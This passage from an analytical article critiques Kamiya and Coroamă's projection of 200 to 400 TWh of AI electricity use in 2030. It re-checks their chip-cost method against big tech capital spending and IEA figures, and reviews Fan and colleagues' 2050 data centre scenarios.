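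The published forecasts varied widely. Goldman Sachs expected AI to use 209 TWh in 2030, and Deloitte expected 230 TWh, or 500 TWh if adoption was high. Schneider Electric's four scenarios ranged from 510 to 880 TWh. SemiAnalysis, whose study Kamiya and Coroamă praise most, forecast only to 2028, but its base case for that year was already about 650 TWh. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected that AI servers in the United States alone would use 165 to 325 TWh in 2028. If the US has half of the world's AI computing, as Kamiya and Coroamă assume elsewhere, that implies 330 to 650 TWh worldwide.

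Two of the sources they trust most gave figures for 2028 that were mostly above their own range for 2030. They sided with the lower forecasts largely because of the cost calculation, so that calculation is worth checking closely.

### 11.4 million GPUs

The calculation has three steps:

- A year has 8,760 hours, so using 100 TWh in a year takes 11.4 gigawatts (GW) of constant power. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts.
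- Nvidia's B200 GPU has a maximum power of 1,000 watts. It would take 11.4 million of them, running flat out all year, to draw 11.4 GW.
- At $30,000 each, those GPUs would cost about $340 billion.

Kamiya and Coroamă chose assumptions that kept their cost estimate low. They used the low end of a price estimate for the B100, a less powerful chip, and assumed that the B200 would cost no more. They also assumed that every AI chip ever sold runs at full power all the time. In one study they cite, the peak power of real workloads was only 37 to 72% of the chips' maximum. If chips draw less power, using the same amount of electricity takes more chips and more money.

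They then estimated how much money would be available, starting from a figure of $500 billion for AI investment in the US over five years. If all of it went on chips, those chips would use 146 TWh a year. Assuming the US has half of the world's AI computing, they doubled these figures to get $1 trillion and about 300 TWh worldwide, the middle of their range. On the same assumptions, chips using 700 TWh a year would cost $2.4 trillion, and chips using 900 TWh would cost $3.1 trillion.

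The $500 billion figure is the weakest part of the argument. They describe it as a target announced by the US government, but it matches the budget of Stargate, a private venture by OpenAI and its partners that President Trump announced in January 2025. If the figure came from Stargate, they used one project's budget to represent all AI investment in the country.

The method works better against more extreme forecasts. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, projected that AI data centres could need 327 GW by 2030. At $30,000 per kilowatt, the chips would cost almost $10 trillion.

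### Servers, cooling and idle time

Kamiya and Coroamă counted only the power drawn by the GPU when they calculated how much electricity use a given sum spent on chips could lead to. The rest of the server and the cooling also use electricity, so consumption could exceed the figure they present as an upper bound.

The table shows how much this matters. Only the first row is their calculation. The others assume, for illustration, that each GPU needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling.

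| Assumption | Average power per GPU | Cost of chips for 100 TWh a year | Yearly use from $1 trillion of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU only, always at full power | 1.0 kW | $340 billion | 290 TWh |
| With server and cooling, always at full power | 1.5 kW | $230 billion | 440 TWh |
| The same, at 70% of full power | 1.05 kW | $330 billion | 310 TWh |
| The same, at 50% of full power | 0.75 kW | $460 billion | 220 TWh |

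At 70% of full power, the two errors almost cancel, so the result is close to the original. The true cost could be lower, because 1.5 kilowatts is probably too little for a B200. Epoch AI used 1.5 kilowatts for the older H100, whose maximum power is 700 watts. The same ratio would give the B200 about 2.1 kilowatts, and at 70% of full power the cost would again be about $230 billion.

The price is uncertain too. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, so they do not pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. But companies also have to replace old chips, which costs money without adding as much to electricity consumption. About $340 billion per 100 TWh is a reasonable central estimate of the chips' cost, but it could easily be a third too high or too low.

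### Two trillion dollars

The assumption about spending has held up much less well. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to a 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. By October 2026 they planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together, that is as much as $1.15 trillion from four companies in two years, while Kamiya and Coroamă had assumed about $1 trillion from the whole world over five years.

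This money pays for chips, but also for buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, and in Amazon's case for warehouses. The IEA (2026) puts the full cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. A $30,000 GPU that needs 1.5 kilowatts costs $20,000 per kilowatt, so chips would be 40 to 50% of the total.

If half of the four companies' spending went on AI chips, and they kept spending at the 2026 rate until 2030, they would buy about $2.1 trillion of chips between 2025 and 2030, not counting purchases by other companies. Based on the range of costs in the table, those chips would use 450 to 900 TWh a year. Half is a generous share, but spending of more than $2 trillion no longer looks unlikely.

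Spending could fall well below the 2026 rate if lenders lose confidence. The IEA expects the largest companies to spend almost all the cash from their operations on capital expenditure in 2026, so they increasingly have to borrow. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Investors also became more cautious late that year, when the share prices of the big cloud companies stopped rising and those of several newer data centre companies fell sharply.

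Chips are also only part of the cost of raising consumption. The IEA expects $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, while their yearly electricity use rises by 465 TWh. That is about $840 billion for each additional 100 TWh, two and a half times the cost of the chips in the 2025 review. At that rate, taking AI from its 2025 level to 700 TWh would cost about $4.6 trillion, on top of any investment in conventional data centres. Kamiya and Coroamă therefore underestimated both how much companies would spend and how much spending the higher forecasts would require.

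### From 155 TWh in 2025

The IEA's estimate for 2025 gives a more direct test. AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh that year, after growing by 50%. These are the growth rates that would take them to each of the figures for 2030:

| Use in 2030 | Growth needed each year from 2025 |
|---|---|
| 200 TWh (bottom of Kamiya and Coroamă's range) | 5% |
| 400 TWh (top of their range) | 21% |
| 465 TWh (IEA's 2026 projection) | 25% |
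| 700 TWh | 35% |
| 900 TWh | 42% |

If AI's electricity consumption kept growing at 50% a year, it would reach almost 1,200 TWh in 2030. Growth would have to slow considerably for consumption to stay below the figures that Kamiya and Coroamă called unrealistic, and by more than half for it to stay within their own range. The bottom of that range now looks very unlikely, because growth would have to drop almost immediately to a third of the 17% rate at which consumption by all data centres grew in 2025.

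A single year's growth rate is a poor guide to the next five years, and Kamiya criticises this kind of extrapolation. The comparison is also inexact because the IEA's figure covers whole facilities, including any ordinary computing done there, but leaves out AI that runs in other data centres.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth. AI chips need specialized fast memory, and the IEA reports that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Bringing a new chip factory into operation takes about two years, so the memory shortage could last until at least late 2027. Buyers wait two to three years for transformers and about five for gas turbines, and a grid connection takes five to ten years in many places. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025.

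The memory shortage alone would not keep AI below 700 TWh. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that there is enough memory for about 25 GW of AI servers a year until 2027. If manufacturers made 25 GW every year from 2026 to 2030, and the servers averaged half of their maximum power, all of these servers together would use about 550 TWh a year. Adding the 155 TWh that AI used in 2025 gives roughly 700 TWh, excluding cooling and assuming that no servers retire. The IEA expects a slower build-up, reaching about 20 GW a year by 2030. The shortage of grid connections may limit AI more than the memory shortage, because it will take longer to fix.

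Plans are a less reliable guide than shipments. By January 2026, large users in Texas had asked to connect over 230 GW, mostly for data centres, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. The IEA does not expect all of these projects to go ahead.

All of these limits concern supply, but companies also need customers for the computing. Kauf (2026) points out in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, that simple text queries use too little electricity to account for the projected growth. The projection implies rapid growth in more demanding uses, such as AI agents. If businesses adopt agents slowly, consumption could fall short of the projection even with the chips and grid connections available.

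### All data centres in 2030

Kamiya and Coroamă also projected the total electricity use of all data centres in 2030. It would be 600 to 800 TWh if the growth of 8 to 13% a year since 2018 continued, or 1,100 to 1,400 TWh if AI pushed growth to 20% a year.

The first range is too narrow. It seems to come from applying both growth rates to 340 TWh, the middle of the 2023 estimate. But the 8% rate starts from the low estimate, 300 TWh, and the 13% rate from the high one, 380 TWh. Applying each rate to its own starting figure gives about 510 to 900 TWh.

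The IEA projects 950 TWh in 2030, above both versions of the trend but below the high-growth case. This implies growth of about 14% a year from 485 TWh in 2025. Despite the surge in investment, the agency left its central projection almost unchanged from the one it made in 2025 because it thought the bottlenecks had also tightened.

The IEA's total is 150 TWh above the 800 TWh at the top of Kamiya and Coroamă's trend range, and AI accounts for less than half of that difference. Their totals include 400 TWh for everything other than AI at both ends of the range, which leaves 400 TWh for AI at the top. The IEA projects 485 TWh for conventional data centres and 465 TWh for AI-focused ones. About 85 TWh of the difference therefore comes from conventional computing and 65 TWh from AI, although the two studies define these categories differently.

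Later figures are slightly higher. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that the IEA projects a total of about 1,000 TWh for 2030 in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports that the agency counted 93 large "AI factories" with a combined projected capacity of about 50 GW. Those sites would use about 440 TWh a year if they ran constantly at full power. Real use would be lower, and some sites may never reach their planned size.

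The IEA's 2025 high case, Lift-Off, put data centre electricity use at more than 1,250 TWh in 2030. If conventional data centres used 485 TWh of that, AI would use over 750 TWh, within the range that Kamiya and Coroamă rejected. The IEA has since moved this case closer to its central projection for the years before 2030. This supports Kamiya and Coroamă's view that 700 TWh or more is unlikely, but "unrealistic" is too strong for a figure the IEA treated as possible.

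Kamiya does not appear to have revised the 200 to 400 TWh projection, and his comments on drafts of the IEA's 2026 report do not show that he agrees with its figures. However, he has since used a higher figure for data centres as a whole. His 2026 paper with Fan and colleagues starts from the IEA's 2025 projections for 2030, of which the central one is about 945 TWh.

### Projecting to 2050

Fan and colleagues extended those projections to 2050 using the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five storylines about population, economic growth and international cooperation that climate models commonly use. Kamiya helped conceive and supervise the study. Fan did the formal analysis and wrote the first draft with Charlie Wilson.

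They assumed that electricity use follows a society's level of digital transformation, as measured by the UN's e-government index, which also covers telecoms infrastructure and education. For each region of the world, the relationship is:

change in ln(electricity use) = β × change in ln(digital index) + ε

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so β is roughly the percentage change in electricity use that goes with a 1% rise in the index. The term ε is a fixed adjustment for each region. Fan and colleagues estimated that β averaged −0.5 in the 2010s, when efficiency offset growing demand, and was 7.5 from 2020, when demand grew faster than efficiency.

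The choice between these two values largely determines the result. Without the regional adjustment, a 20% rise in the index would cut electricity use by 9% with the first value and almost quadruple it with the second. Each value comes from only a handful of regions over about five years. Fan and colleagues acknowledge there are too few observations for a conventional statistical model, and say they use the estimates only to build scenarios.

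In the middle storyline, data centres use about 2,500 TWh in 2050, or almost 5% of the world's electricity. The range around that figure is 770 to 4,300 TWh, and the low end is less than the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. The paper's headline range for all five storylines, 1,800 to 5,000 TWh, makes the result look more certain than it is because it excludes the lower part of the middle storyline's range.

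The most useful finding is that the two values of β account for more of the uncertainty in North America and Europe than the five storylines do. Modellers who vary only population and economic growth will therefore miss most of the uncertainty about data centres there. In Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, the storylines matter more.

Fan and colleagues also estimated how clean data centres' electricity would have to be. They gave data centres 1% of the carbon dioxide that the world can still emit within each temperature limit. In the middle storyline, keeping to 1.5°C would require their electricity to emit no more than about 70 to 100 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour from 2030, compared with 380 grams in 2020. This emissions limit depends heavily on the 1% share, which Fan and colleagues chose to be strict.

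Besides exceeding the 2025 review's five-year limit, the study goes against the review's warning not to average key parameters, because Fan and colleagues averaged two periods to get their lower value of β. However, it has several scenarios, as the review recommends, and Fan and colleagues say they are not trying to predict the future. Planners can use the study to test decisions against a wide range of outcomes, but the 2,500 TWh figure should not be quoted alone as a forecast.

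The 2025 review did not fully keep to its own five-year limit either. It lists as a poor practice extrapolating more than five years from baseline data with growth rates based on expert judgement. The 600 to 800 TWh projection runs seven years from a 2023 baseline, although its growth rates come from past data. The 1,100 to 1,400 TWh projection is an example of the poor practice because it relies on a 20% rate that is a judgement.
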